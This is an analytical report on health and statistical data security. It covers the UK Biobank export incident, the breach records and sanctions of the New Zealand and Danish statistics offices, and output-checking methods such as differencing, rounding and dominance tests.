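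UK Biobank was already paying a contractor to search the internet and the dark web routinely, and it ran its own searches for exposed participant data, but none of these searches found any of the listings. The company that runs the platform also monitors for suspicious activity, including unusual downloads, but only after it has happened, and the committee mentions no alert about these exports. Researchers regularly export large files of results, so another large file may not have looked unusual.

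The committee's risk expert concluded that without the anonymous email UK Biobank "may not have been aware" of the sales. The expert also considered it difficult to build a system that would detect such listings with high confidence. That is a reasonable excuse for missing an advertisement in Chinese on a consumer website, but less so for missing the exports, which took place on UK Biobank's own system.

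### Closing the gap and reopening

UK Biobank's first remedy was a strict limit on the size of exported files and daily monitoring of all exports. It hoped to reopen within weeks with these measures in place. A size limit would make it harder to remove the whole database, but it is a crude way to tell participant records from results. A participant number, month of birth, sex and a few diagnosis codes can fit in 40 characters, so a file covering all 500,000 participants could take up only about 20 megabytes. A legitimate file from a genetic study, with a line for each of several million variants, can be many times larger.

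The committee went further and recommended that the platform stay closed until UK Biobank could check outputs, first by hand and later with an automated airlock. UK Biobank had previously rejected manual checking as too labour-intensive, estimating that it would need more than 80 full-time staff. The committee repeats this estimate without showing how UK Biobank reached it. The estimate could be reasonable, since UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers when the platform closed, or roughly 350 for each checker. If each checker cost £50,000 a year, the total would be about £4 million. That is a lot for a charity, but a fifth of what Wellcome gave to establish the platform. UK Biobank could have checked a smaller number of exports by hand while it waited for the software, which is roughly what it now plans to do.

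UK Biobank has given several dates for the automated airlock, partly because it has two parts. The committee expected the part that receives and holds files by November 2026. The part that uses AI to decide whether a file contains participant data was due between April and June 2027, although elsewhere the committee gives early 2027 for the whole system. Collins had told participants in April to expect the airlock around the end of 2026.

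UK Biobank describes the system as the first of its kind, so there is no record of how often such a checker makes mistakes. The committee is therefore too confident when it writes that the incident "should no longer be possible" once output checking of either kind is in place. Some exports, such as AI models trained on participant records, will be difficult for any checker. The committee itself sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt such a model to reproduce the records.

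In the summer, Collins told researchers that access would return in phases from September. They would not be able to export any results until later in the year, when exports would be checked manually and capacity would be limited. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, outside experts would first have to vouch for the platform's security, and the bodies supplying health records would have to approve. UK Biobank also promises controls on uploads from untrusted sources.

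In mid-September, researchers were still asking in the comments when they could log in. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese business news report of 13 November, states that Collins made an announcement on 22 October. He said that an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met its requirements, and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the health data bodies. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a meeting on 16 December, lists an update for researchers on the "staged reopening" and on what they will be able to take off the platform. Access was therefore close to returning, or had begun to return, more than seven months after the closure.

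The closure stopped analyses mid-run, and researchers wrote to UK Biobank about thesis deadlines and funded milestones they were going to miss. UK Biobank has extended every project by six months. By 22 May, only 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing.

### Whether the incident counts against secure facilities

Defenders of secure facilities tend to treat UK Biobank as an exception. BMJ Group's *Trust without safeguards* calls it "an outlier" among British data services. It argues that researchers are not experts in disclosure risk, so a mature service lets them analyse the data but has somebody else decide what may leave. HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* says that ways of managing the risk already exist, and calls for independent oversight and accreditation. On this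 view, UK Biobank's platform lacked output checking, which would have caught a table with half a million rows, so its failure is not evidence against secure facilities that check outputs.

UK Biobank had described itself in much the same language as the facilities that do check outputs. It told researchers the platform was a "trusted, scalable environment". It also says it based its security on vetting, contracts and de-identification "within the 'Five safes' framework". According to medConfidential's *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026), UK Biobank told its funders that it ran a secure data environment.

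Even after the incident, the committee wrote that UK Biobank "adopts the Five Safes framework", and counted UK Biobank's review of researchers' publications as "safe outputs". medConfidential rightly objects that this does not match the definition on the page the committee links to. Safe outputs is about what results could reveal, whereas UK Biobank's review mainly checked that papers matched their approved projects, long after the files had left.

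If a platform stops counting as a secure facility once it leaks, the record of secure facilities will never include a leak. No leak could then count against the model, and a clean record would not be evidence for it. Supporters of the model can avoid this problem only by settling what qualifies as a secure facility before anything goes wrong.

There is good evidence that people had recognised the need for output checking at UK Biobank before the incident. NHS England and the government had made it a condition for family doctors' records in 2025. In a procurement notice, UK Biobank told suppliers that it might need an output checking system to be certified as a trusted research environment, so it did not yet hold that certificate. medConfidential, which had little reason to protect the reputation of secure facilities, had raised the same point in March. It is therefore legitimate to leave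 the incident out of the record of facilities that check outputs.

The rule must also apply to successes. If UK Biobank's failure is excluded because its platform had no output checking, then its years without known incidents, and those of similar platforms that also lack it, cannot count as evidence that the full model works. Anyone counting secure facilities with no known incidents should first establish which of them check outputs.

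The exports also cast some doubt on the model itself. Facilities that check outputs still rely on vetting, training, contracts and monitoring, and many let researchers log in remotely. UK Biobank had all four of those safeguards, and none of them stopped the exports. By the reasoning of the Five Safes, output checking could have made up for the weakness of the others, but a facility that relies heavily on one check is in a weaker position than one with five strong safeguards.

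The incident is above all a reason not to treat a facility's description of itself as evidence of its security. Before April 2026, anyone compiling a list of secure research facilities from their own websites would have included UK Biobank, and its participants had little other information to judge it by. In July the Department of Health and Social Care published guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which again centres on the Five Safes, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). UK Biobank had already presented a platform with no output checking as fitting those five headings. Accreditation would add something only if the assessors tested whether they could take a file of participant records out.

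## Rule violations inside national statistics facilities

The national statistics offices of New Zealand and Denmark keep microdata on computers they control and check the results researchers take away, which UK Biobank did not do. Both have released some information about how often researchers still break the rules.

### New Zealand

Stats NZ runs the Integrated Data Infrastructure (IDI), a collection of de-identified tax, health, education, court and census records that covers nearly everyone in New Zealand. Applicants must show that they can do this kind of analysis, attend confidentiality training and make a declaration of secrecy that binds them for life. They generally work in secure rooms, called data labs, that Stats NZ has approved. Stats NZ staff review their results before release.

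*Breaches of IDI policy* (Beagle, 2018) was the first detailed request for the IDI's record. Beagle, who chaired the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, used the country's official information law to ask about every breach of the access rules since the IDI began. The request covered which rule each person had broken, whether they worked for Stats NZ, how long the breach went unnoticed, what punishment followed and, if known, what the person was trying to do, which matters most for telling a mistake from a theft. Stats NZ replied with a letter and a table of breaches.

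The news site Stuff reported more than 100 breaches since 2015, according to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Most were rounding errors by researchers, and officials said no citizen's privacy had been breached. The summary does not break the total down by year, offender or punishment. It mentions researchers given access since 2018, so the total may come from a later release than the one Beagle received.

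Stats NZ's *Microdata Output Guide* (2020) includes random rounding to base three, which turns every count into a nearby multiple of three. A count of seven usually becomes six and sometimes nine, so a reader of the table cannot tell what the true number was. A rounding error here means that a researcher forgot this step and submitted the exact count. If staff notice, they send the table back before anyone outside sees it. Otherwise the exact count is released, which is harmless when the count is 4,211 but may not be when it is one or two.

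The officials' assurance is therefore plausible for most of these cases, but it is an office's judgement of its own facility. It could mean that staff caught every error before release, or only that, although some exact counts were released, nobody is known to have learned anything from them.

The IDI had admitted more than 1,400 researchers since 2018, so the total comes to about seven violations for every 100 researchers. This rate is rough, because the two figures cover different periods and one person may account for several violations. Violations per result submitted would be a better measure, since someone who submits 200 tables has many more chances to forget the rounding than someone who submits two.

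Stats NZ also audits the data labs every year. When Ryan (2018), in *IDI Security policies and audits*, asked for these audits, Stats NZ extended its deadline because it had to tell each of the 33 labs that its audits would be released. Yearly audits can check whether a lab has the right locks and computers, but they are less likely to catch someone copying figures from a screen.

The *Data and Statistics Act 2022* has since given Stats NZ more ways to respond to violations. It sets out researchers' obligations, creates offences, and lets Stats NZ issue compliance notices and infringement notices. The notices seem useful because an office that can only warn or prosecute will probably do little about a forgotten rounding step.

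### How results leave Statistics Denmark

Under Statistics Denmark's *Rules for data safety under the microdata scheme* (2022), researchers may log in from their institution or from home, but not from a library, a café or a train. They release their own results, such as tables, through a transfer tool that scans each file for microdata and shows a warning if it finds any. The researcher can dismiss the warning and send the file anyway, and staff check files afterwards.

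The same mistake therefore has different consequences in the two countries. In New Zealand, if a researcher accidentally includes a page of individual records in her results, the reviewer should stop it. In Denmark in 2022, if she dismissed the warning, the page went to her by email, and Statistics Denmark then had to ask her to delete it from her computer and mailbox. The office relied on her word that she had done so, much as UK Biobank does with its old downloads.

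The number of files helps to explain the Danish choice. Researchers took out just over 250,000 files in 2022, up from 110,000 in 2015, according to Statistics Denmark's *Årsrapport for Forskningsservice 2022* (2023), the annual report of its research service. That is about 1,000 every working day. If a careful check took ten minutes, checking them all would require more than 20 full-time staff. By early 2024 the office's staff were checking about 40% of files, or nearly 20,000 in three months, according to Statistics Denmark's *Kvartalsrapport 1 Kvartal 2024*.

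The office defines microdata strictly. A list of de-identified personal numbers counts, even with no other information, and so does a dataset that the researchers collected themselves and brought into the facility. A chart can also break the rule, because some programs save the observations behind a figure inside the image file, where a reader can't see them but can extract them. *Hjemsendelse af analyseresultater*, the export rules that the Danish Health Data Authority applies to its own researchers, also requires every exported file to be readable, presumably because nobody can check a file they can't open.

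Many Danish violations will therefore have revealed nothing to an outsider. A researcher who emails herself ten rows she was already allowed to see on screen has broken the rule, but nobody else sees them unless someone gets into her mailbox or laptop. The annual report gives no estimate of how many of the exported files anyone else saw.

### Who is punished

In 2022, Statistics Denmark responded more severely when researchers took out microdata than when they took out tables with small counts. A researcher who took out a table with fewer than three people in a cell, which can reveal information about those people, normally had to delete it and explain what had happened. A researcher who took out microdata immediately lost access to every project, as did everyone else working on projects owned by the same institution. Access stayed closed until the institution explained the breach and submitted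 a plan to prevent another. The office's executive board then set the penalty, which depended partly on whether the breach was intentional.

| First offence under the 2022 rules | Institution loses access for | Researcher loses access for |
|---|---|---|
| Exports microdata by accident | 1 month | 1 month |
| Exports microdata knowingly, to find a fault in a program | 2 months | 2 months |
| Exports microdata to try to identify someone | 3 months | Permanently |
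| Reveals a password through carelessness | 1 month | 1 month |
| Reveals a password deliberately | 3 months | 3 months |

Statistics Denmark punished the institution that owned the project, even if the offender worked somewhere else. Its reason was that it knows the institutions well but knows little about their individual researchers, so it must rely on the institutions to vouch for them. This makes some sense, because a head of department who could lose a month of everyone's work has a strong reason to make sure that new doctoral students have read the rules.

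Collective punishment also gives colleagues a reason to keep quiet. Someone who finds ten rows of microdata in an old email can report them, in which case the department loses access, or delete them and say nothing. Statistics Denmark tried to counter this by treating researchers who reported their own breach more leniently. It could reopen access as soon as it understood what had happened, and it ignored that breach when setting any later penalty. UK Biobank's guidance on code sites contained no such provision.

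By 2022 Statistics Denmark was drafting rules that would punish the individual more directly in minor cases. Its newer *Sanction rules* distinguishes "less severe" breaches, meaning accidents and thoughtless acts, from "severe" ones, meaning conscious acts such as trying to identify a person. A single less severe breach now closes only the researcher's access and the project concerned, until the office approves a report. Penalties rise if the same institution has another breach within two years, and the office can eventually cancel the institution's authorisation. When judging severity, the office considers how much was exported, whether the researcher reported the breach and whether they ignored the tool's warning.

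The new rules are milder on one point, breaches committed while troubleshooting. In 2022, a researcher who knowingly exported records to find a fault in a program faced a heavier penalty than one who did so by accident. The newer rules give identification during troubleshooting as an example of a less severe breach. The office seems to have decided that people who break rules to get their work done are more like careless researchers than malicious ones. That is probably right about their motives, but the change removes a distinction that would help explain the figures.

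Even the 2022 rules, which set a three-month penalty for a first deliberate attempt to identify someone, were more lenient toward institutions than the UK Data Service's year-long suspension.

### Nine years of Danish closures

Statistics Denmark tightened its rules in 2014. It has published the number of closures for each year from 2014 to 2022 and the steps it took to reduce them.

| Year | Closures | New measures that year |
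|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 24 | Stricter penalties |
| 2015 | 19 | Information meetings with institutions |
| 2016 | 20 | Data security seminar |
| 2017 | 17 | Seminar, new transfer system |
| 2018 | 9 | Seminar |
| 2019 | 5 | Seminar, second version of the transfer system |
| 2020 | 7 | None listed |
| 2021 | 11 | None listed |
| 2022 | 1 | None listed |

These add up to 113 closures at fewer than 113 institutions, since the 11 closures in 2021 involved only nine. Statistics Denmark does not name the institutions in its annual report, so an outsider can't tell whether the same few universities appear year after year or the problem is spread evenly across the 528 institutions authorised in 2022.

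After only one closure in 2022, Statistics Denmark doubted its checks, so it reorganised them and retrained the staff who carried them out. In the first three months of 2023, those staff found four cases of exported microdata, and the office closed four institutions for a month each, according to its *Kvartalsrapport om datasikkerhed og leveringstider i Forskningsservice* (2023).

This jump is unlikely to be due to chance. Four of the five cases recorded over five quarters came in the last one. If each case had been equally likely to turn up in any quarter, the probability of at least four falling in the last would be less than 1%. It is much more likely that the retrained checkers were finding what their predecessors had missed than that researchers suddenly became more careless in January 2023. During 2022 the research service moved experienced staff to build a new data portal, and many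 posts were vacant by the end of the year. The annual report attributes slow data deliveries to these staffing problems, and checking may have suffered as well.

The office deserves credit for doubting the fall in its annual total from 11 cases to one, looking for cases it had missed, and publishing the results.

The longer decline is probably real, though smaller than it appears in the table. In 2015 the office closed an institution for about every 5,800 files that researchers took out. Four cases in a quarter, at the 2022 volume of files, is about one case per 16,000 files. That is a fall of nearly two-thirds, provided the checkers in 2015 were about as good as the retrained checkers in 2023. Using the 2022 figure would give a fall of nearly 98%.

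Statistics Denmark reported no closures in the first three quarters of 2024. Its staff found breaches, but these showed no pattern at the institutions concerned and led to no sanctions. *Kvartalsrapport 2 kvartal 2024* attributes the fall in cases "presumably" to a new transfer module, and *Kvartalsrapport 3 kvartal 2024* gives the same explanation. The module points to the part of the file that may be a problem, and the researcher must explain the file before it can leave.

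The module may well have helped, since a specific warning is harder to dismiss than a vague one. But the policy on sanctions had been changing too. Under the 2022 rules, a single export of microdata was enough to close an institution. So either the 2024 breaches were all minor, such as tables with small cells, or the office was already applying its milder rules. If it was, the zero closures in 2024 can't be compared with the 24 in 2014, because some of the 2014 cases would not have closed an institution under the milder rules.

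Statistics Denmark then reduced what its quarterly reports had to cover. In early 2023, the first required item was users' breaches. The list of required contents in its *Kvartalsrapport om datasikkerhed og leveringstider i Forskningsservice 4. kvartal 2024* (2025) no longer includes them.

### Comparing the two countries

| Body and period | Users | Known violations | Known disclosures | Source |
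|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stats NZ, since 2015 | More than 1,400 admitted since 2018 | More than 100, mostly rounding errors | None, according to officials | IAPP |
| Statistics Denmark, 2014–2022 | About 8,000 in 2022, of whom 3,665 were active | 113 closures | Not stated | Statistics Denmark |
| Statistics Denmark, January–March 2023 | Not stated | 4 closures, all for exported microdata | Not stated | Statistics Denmark |
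| Statistics Denmark, January–March 2024 | Not stated | Some breaches, no closures | Not stated | Statistics Denmark |

The New Zealand figure is seven per 100 users, about five times the Danish figure of 1.4. The two offices count different things, so the gap doesn't show that New Zealand's researchers are more careless. Most of the violations in the New Zealand total are errors in tables, which the Danish office normally settles with a letter and leaves out of its count of closures. If Denmark counted every table with a cell that was too small, its total would be higher and might be far higher. New Zealand's total might be close to zero if it included only exported microdata, because reviewers are supposed to stop such files before they leave.

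Working conditions also differ. A New Zealand researcher in a data lab has less chance to photograph the screen unseen than a Danish researcher working at home. Neither total can include many violations of this kind, though, because staff check the files researchers send, not what they do at the screen.

### Mistakes, shortcuts and malice

Ritchie argues that well-meaning error is far more common than theft, and that training reduces it. If this is right, a statistics office gains more from teaching honest people to avoid mistakes than from designing every rule around a hypothetical thief. Both national records fit the first claim. Most of New Zealand's violations were forgotten or incorrect rounding. Statistics Denmark lists eight kinds of breach, mainly drawn from those it has seen since 2014, none of which involves an attempt to steal records or identify a person.

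Two of the eight are plain mistakes. In one, a researcher excludes a few people with extreme incomes from her analysis by typing their de-identified numbers into her program. Months later she exports the program to keep it safe, and the numbers go with it. In the other, she exports a log, the file in which statistical software records what it has done, without realising that it contains a few rows of data. The transfer tool warns her both times, and both times she assumes the warning is a false alarm.

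A third researcher misunderstands the rule and exports the records that his own team collected and brought into the facility, because he thinks of them as his. Training should work well for him, since a one-sentence explanation would correct the misunderstanding.

The other five are mostly shortcuts. A researcher:

- emails a list of de-identified personal numbers to a Statistics Denmark employee who is helping to fix an error;
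- forgets his phone, has a deadline that day and borrows a colleague's login;
- copies results from the screen by hand on the way to a meeting;
- photographs the screen to show a supervisor what has gone wrong;
- shares the screen remotely with a colleague who has permission to see the same data.

Some of these people may not have known the rule, but the man who borrowed the login because he was in a hurry almost certainly did, since the office tells every user that passwords are personal.

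"Well-meaning error" therefore covers two problems that need different solutions. Researchers who don't realise that a log contains microdata need better training or a better warning, while those who knowingly break the rule to meet a deadline need a permitted route that is nearly as quick. For some of these cases, Statistics Denmark lets the researcher save the problem file inside the facility and tell the supervisor or the employee where to find it. But the supervisor must also have access to the project, and if that takes a week to arrange, the researcher will still be tempted to use a phone.

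Conditions in New Zealand make such temptations more likely because they slow down permitted work. About 1,000 researchers had signed up to the IDI by late 2025, but the budget covered only 550, according to *Stats NZ* (2025), a report by the public broadcaster RNZ. Stats NZ emailed the researchers that its main shared workspace had 1% of its capacity left and asked them to delete old tables. A year earlier, the Treasury had told ministers that the inflexible system caused "inefficiencies and security risk". A researcher in Gisborne told RNZ that having to use a data lab was itself a barrier. None of this is evidence that anyone in New Zealand has taken a shortcut, and the statistics minister says officials have assured him that the IDI will remain secure.

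The two records are weaker evidence about malicious violations. Staff who check exported files are well placed to catch a careless person who sends a log through the official tool, but a thief has good reason to avoid the tool and photograph the screen at home instead. Thefts therefore probably make up a smaller share of known violations than of all violations, though nobody can calculate the difference from these figures.

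The cause that an office records may also depend on the offender's account. After a breach, Statistics Denmark asks the institution to explain what happened, then decides whether the act was thoughtless or deliberate. A researcher who looked up a neighbour has good reason to say that he was testing his program. The office can compare his story with the exported file and catch some lies from the file's size, but not small ones.

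There is reasonably good evidence for Ritchie's claim that honest mistakes are more common than theft, but it does not show that theft is the smaller risk. One borrowed account at UK Biobank was apparently enough to put tables covering 500,000 people up for sale, while a hundred missed rounding steps may have harmed nobody. A statistics office could agree with Ritchie about honest mistakes and still spend most of its security budget on preventing theft.

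### Whether training reduces violations

The Danish figures are the best available test of the second half of Ritchie's argument, and they support it only modestly. Closures fell from 24 in 2014 to 5 in 2019, while the office held meetings and seminars on data security almost every year. The fall is more impressive because the amount of exported material rose over the longer period.

The timing suggests that the software helped at least as much as the training. Information meetings began in 2015 and a seminar followed in 2016, but there were still 20 closures in 2016 and 17 in 2017. The large drop came in 2018, the year after the new transfer system arrived, and closures fell again in 2019, when the office released a second version. Seminars may take a few years to have an effect, and they may have made people more willing to heed the tool's warnings. But the first three years suggest that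 training alone would have brought slow improvement.

The fall has other possible explanations. The stricter penalties of 2014 may have prompted institutions to check their own files, though that effect can't be measured because there are no comparable figures for earlier years. The checkers may also have become less thorough well before anyone noticed in 2022. Closures then rose from five in 2019 to 11 in 2021, two years in which the office listed no new measure. People forgetting their training could explain the rise, but the numbers are so small that it could also be due to chance in a few departments.

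Statistics Denmark has since introduced a test in which users must correctly answer ten randomly chosen questions about the rules on exporting results. It planned to make the test compulsory for everyone in 2024. There were no closures in the first three quarters of that year, which the office attributed to the new transfer module.

A quiz should help researchers who mistakenly think they are allowed to export their own team's data. It will do less to stop researchers from borrowing a login, because they probably already know the rules about passwords.

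The office could have learned much more by requiring half the institutions to take the test in 2023 and the other half a year later. If it had checked both groups' files equally closely, the difference in breaches would have measured the effect of training separately from the effects of the new software and penalties. With only four serious cases in a quarter, it would also have needed to count lesser breaches, such as dismissed warnings and tables with small cells. Its transfer system logs exports, and its checkers were already finding such breaches in 2024.

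## Confidential information revealed by approved results

Statistics Denmark's staff look for microdata in the files researchers take out. A file without microdata can still reveal something about one person if a reader combines it with another file or with facts she already knows. Preventing this is harder than spotting microdata.

### One pupil found by subtraction

Suppose the economist who studies pupils changing school at fourteen wants to publish figures for one town. Forty pupils there changed school, and she counts how many later passed maths. The smallest number in her table is 14, above the department's normal minimum of 10, so the checker approves the table. A year later, a journal's referee asks her to leave out pupils who arrived from abroad, because their earlier exam records are missing. The checker approves her new table too.

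| Pupils who changed school | Passed maths | Failed maths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First table: all of them | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| Second table: without arrivals from abroad | 26 | 13 | 39 |
| First minus second | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The only pupil who had arrived from abroad failed, so a neighbour who remembers which family moved to the town from another country now knows that their daughter failed. The economist who produced the results and the checker who approved them both followed the rules. Statisticians call this kind of disclosure differencing.

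Differencing also works on averages. If 20 employees earn £31,000 on average and 19 of them earn £30,000 on average, the twentieth earns £50,000. If both averages were rounded to the nearest £100, the calculated salary would still be within £2,000 of the true one.

Derrick, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a comprehensive theory and practice of output SDC*, sort statistics into "safe" and "unsafe". One test is whether a reader could learn something by comparing a statistic with the same statistic calculated on one more person (differencing). Another is whether small numbers or extreme values make it risky. Counts, averages and medians are unsafe, so someone has to check them. Regression coefficients are safe, such as the average change in exam marks that goes with changing school, after allowing for family income. The main exception is a regression so detailed that it amounts to a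 table.

How much a table discloses also depends on what its readers know. Lowthian and Ritchie (2017), in *Ensuring the confidentiality of statistical outputs from the ADRN*, a guide for a British network of research centres, describe a hypothetical survey table showing five black men, all in fair health. A black man called John Smith has told his local paper that he took part in the survey. If the survey had only five black male respondents, readers can tell that his health is fair. If it had fifteen, and the table covers only those who gave usable income figures, readers probably can't tell, because few people would know whether his figures were usable.

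This is one of the reasons Lowthian and Ritchie give for thinking that research results are much less risky than official tables. Researchers choose their own samples, often in ways a reader can't guess. They also transform the data, and they mostly want complicated statistics that describe whole populations. This is all true of a lot of research, but the first reason is weaker than it was, because many journals now make authors publish code that shows line by line who was in the sample. With that code, the neighbour in the example would not need to guess how the two tables differed.

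### Which rules would have protected the pupil

A minimum count keeps cells with only one or two people in them from being published. It didn't protect the pupil, and a higher minimum wouldn't have either, because subtracting a table of 3,999 pupils from a table of the same pupils plus one still isolates the extra pupil.

Alves and Ritchie show in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens* that a single table can also meet a minimum count and still disclose confidential information. One table reports that 10% of 20 men with diabetes carry a genetic marker, which means two men. In another, all 20 men with diabetes are overweight or obese. The group is well above the usual minimum size, but anyone who knows that a particular man is in it learns that he is overweight or obese.

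Tables about businesses need a different test, because one large firm can account for nearly all of a total. In an example from Lowthian and Ritchie, four paper manufacturers in one district turn over £48,000, £45,000, £3,000 and £2,000, and the published total is £98,000. The owner of the second-largest firm subtracts her own turnover from the total and gets £53,000, only about 10% above the largest firm's true figure.

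Dominance tests are designed to detect totals like this one. The p% test compares the combined figure for the smaller firms with the figure for the largest. Here the two small firms add £5,000, a little over 10% of the largest firm's £48,000. Lowthian and Ritchie suggest a margin of 5% for data that are not very sensitive, 15% for moderately sensitive data and 25% for very sensitive data, so this total would pass at the lowest margin and fail at the other two. The NK test measures the share of the total held by the largest few firms, which here is 95% for the top two.

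Neither test would have protected the pupil, because every pupil adds exactly one to a count. The tests don't always protect firms either. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024), a guide for data services, notes that some data providers are not concerned about every rule, and that dominance rules are typically the ones left out.

New Zealand's random rounding to base three would have helped. Under that method, 14 usually becomes 15 and sometimes 12, while 13 usually becomes 12 and sometimes 15. The two published figures might then be equal or differ by three in either direction, so the neighbour couldn't tell that the true difference was one. Most of New Zealand's known violations are forgotten rounding steps, and this example shows why they are not always trivial.

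If researchers randomly rounded the same count again for each of many tables, a reader could average the rounded values and recover the 14. Stats NZ therefore tells researchers to round a repeated count in the same direction every time, even in a separate set of results, and warns that they have to check this by hand. UK Biobank also tells its researchers to calculate totals from the rounded figures, because an exact total would let a reader work back to the raw counts.

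The last safeguard is the checker's judgement, and facilities differ in how much of it they allow. In a rules-based system, checkers release every table that meets the minimum and no others. In a principles-based system, the minimum is a rule of thumb. A researcher who seldom asks for exceptions can request one for a result that is harmless and important, and a checker can refuse a table that meets the minimum.

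Alves and Ritchie argue that the principles-based system is safer as well as more flexible. Because researchers can ask for exceptions, the facility can set its normal minimum at ten instead of three without blocking valuable work. Strict rules also grow unwieldy as people try to cover every case, and one threshold rule went from 17 clear words to 47 vague ones. But strict rules suit automated checking. Statistics Norway's online service accepts only results for which it has a rule, starts from a minimum of 1,000 people and gives its decision immediately. Alves and Ritchie report that users like it.

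Under either system, someone has to see both tables to protect the pupil. A checker who received them together would probably notice that the totals were 40 and 39, but a different checker who received the second table a year later, or as part of another researcher's project, almost certainly wouldn't. *ABS DataLab output checking tools* (Chien 2024) describes this problem at the Australian Bureau of Statistics, where results from different projects may each meet strict rules but still create a differencing risk together.

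The Bureau proposes to fix this by making small random changes to counts, using the cell key method. Each record has a random number, and the numbers of all the records in a cell together determine how much the published count changes. A count of the same people therefore changes by the same amount in every project, so averaging the published counts doesn't reveal the true one. If one person is left out, the random change is usually different, which hides the true difference between the two counts. This protects the pupil even if nobody remembers the first table. When Chien wrote, selected researchers were testing a version for counts.

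### How well people check

Facilities know little about how often their checkers make mistakes. Green and colleagues, drawing on a March 2024 retreat with 20 participants from 15 organisations, report that services have not agreed on what to measure beyond response times. Counting the requests a service handles is easy but not very informative, and counting emails between checkers and researchers could encourage bad habits. There is therefore no good published error rate to compare with the Danish or New Zealand figures.

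The usual precaution is to have two people check each result. Green and colleagues say it is unclear whether they should work independently or one after the other. Working one after the other saves time because the second checker sees only what the first has approved, but she may trust that approval too much.

Independent checking would also let a facility estimate how many problems both checkers missed. Suppose one checker finds 20 problems in a batch, the other finds 15, and ten of these are the same. The second checker found half of the first checker's problems, so she probably finds about half of all problems, which puts the total at about 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain unnoticed. The estimate would be too low for problems that are hard for everyone to find, such as differencing between projects, but it would be better than no figure. Green and colleagues already list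 the number of problems that one checker missed and another caught as a possible measure.

Checkers can also be too strict. A checker may have to answer for approving a disclosive table, but refusing a harmless one only annoys a researcher. Green and colleagues warn that this encourages over-protection, which a service would struggle to monitor because the decisions are subjective. Two careful checkers may well disagree about Mr Smith without either being obviously wrong.

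The theory that checkers rely on is also incomplete. Derrick and colleagues sort research statistics into 14 groups, each containing statistics with the same disclosure risks. In 2023 they considered only two groups (counts, and simple totals or averages) to be very well understood. Two more had confirmed guidance, seven had provisional guidance, and they had not done a basic analysis of the other three. They add that output checking lags well behind other kinds of data protection, such as de-identification.

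The work of checking results is growing. Researchers opened 24,037 sessions in the Australian facility in 2021–22, 55% more than the year before. Chien says that checking every result by hand is unaffordable at that scale and prone to human error. But Alves and Ritchie estimate, from experience rather than a count, that 80% to 90% of results are routine and need less attention.

*A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO, a free British software tool designed to automate the routine part of checking. A researcher produces a table with her usual command, then repeats the command with the word "acro" in front. The software tests the table against the facility's minimum counts and dominance rules and marks it as a pass, a fail or a case for review. She can hide or round the risky cells, or write a reason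 for an exception. A human checker then reviews the table, the test results and any explanation she gave, and decides whether to release it.

This should reduce careless mistakes, such as miscounted cells. It also shows researchers their errors straight away, which probably teaches them more than a refusal two days later. But Preen and colleagues say that a pass does not certify a result as safe, and that the software does not yet compare one table with another. They explain that facilities often have no clear rules for such comparisons, and that the software checks each result as the researcher produces it, so it would first have to find all the others. SACRO would therefore pass both of the economist's tables.

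Five British facilities helped to develop SACRO by testing whether it would install and giving feedback from researchers and checkers. Preen and colleagues list health data services in Scotland, England and Wales among those now deploying it. Feedback from users can show that they find the tool useful, but not that checkers miss fewer disclosures when they use it. A facility could measure this by mixing deliberately disclosive tables with ordinary ones and counting how many of the disclosive tables are approved by two human checkers, and how many by one checker using SACRO.

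### Few public cases

It is very hard to find a public case in which somebody learned a confidential fact from a result that a research facility had approved. The checkers' guides don't contain one, and their examples of the paper manufacturers, the diabetic men and Mr Smith are all invented.

The guides do report less serious problems. Some facilities used to release results to researchers provisionally and check them again before publication. Green and colleagues say most researchers kept to this system, but there were "regular mistakes" in which researchers presented results publicly before the final check. They also know of two cases in which researchers asked to release results on a subject outside their approved project. These events may not have revealed anything about anyone. Green and colleagues list the great damage a breach could do as one argument for checking results, but add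 "Little evidence to date".

Lowthian and Ritchie refer to many years of releasing research results "with very few problems", and they call the risk of disclosure negligible. They don't say what the problems were, so we can't tell whether they were minor, such as tables withdrawn before anyone read them, or serious, such as a patient being identified.

Ritchie or colleagues at the University of the West of England wrote or co-wrote nearly all of the guides and papers above, and they helped to develop SACRO. In *Setting national and international standards for data governance*, a submission to the body that grades British research, the university says that its researchers provide training and guidance to all the secure research facilities in the UK. The submission lists nine countries that have adopted principles-based checking, but in two of them, Norway and Luxembourg, Alves and Ritchie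 describe a major service that applies strict rules automatically. The group knows the subject better than almost anyone, but when it calls the risk negligible, it is partly judging its own methods.

### Reconstruction from many tables

The differencing example needed only two tables. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved a much more general result for data holders that answer many questions about the same people.

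Dinur and Nissim considered a file that holds one secret yes-or-no answer for each of *n* people, and a service that tells anyone roughly how many people in any group they choose answered yes. They showed that if the service's errors are always much smaller than the square root of *n*, someone can recover nearly everyone's answer by asking about enough random groups. Both the number of questions and the amount of computing are manageable.

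For a file of 10,000 people, the square root is 100, but random rounding to base three never changes a count by more than two. That hides the pupil from a neighbour who has two tables, but it would give almost no protection against someone who could ask about tens of thousands of overlapping groups. A typical facility isn't necessarily this exposed, because researchers ask about groups that interest them and outsiders see only what gets published. But the theorem does show that a data holder can't safely release unlimited accurate results, even if each one is harmless by itself.

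The US Census Bureau tested whether the tables it published from the 2010 census could reveal confidential information. The Bureau publishes tables for every census block, which in a city is often one street block. Each table narrows down who could live there. Suppose a block has three residents whose average age is 30 and whose median age is also 30. The other two ages must then add up to 60. If another table shows that one resident is 3 years old, the remaining resident must be 57. With enough tables and a powerful computer, someone can use the same reasoning to produce a list of residents for every block in the country.

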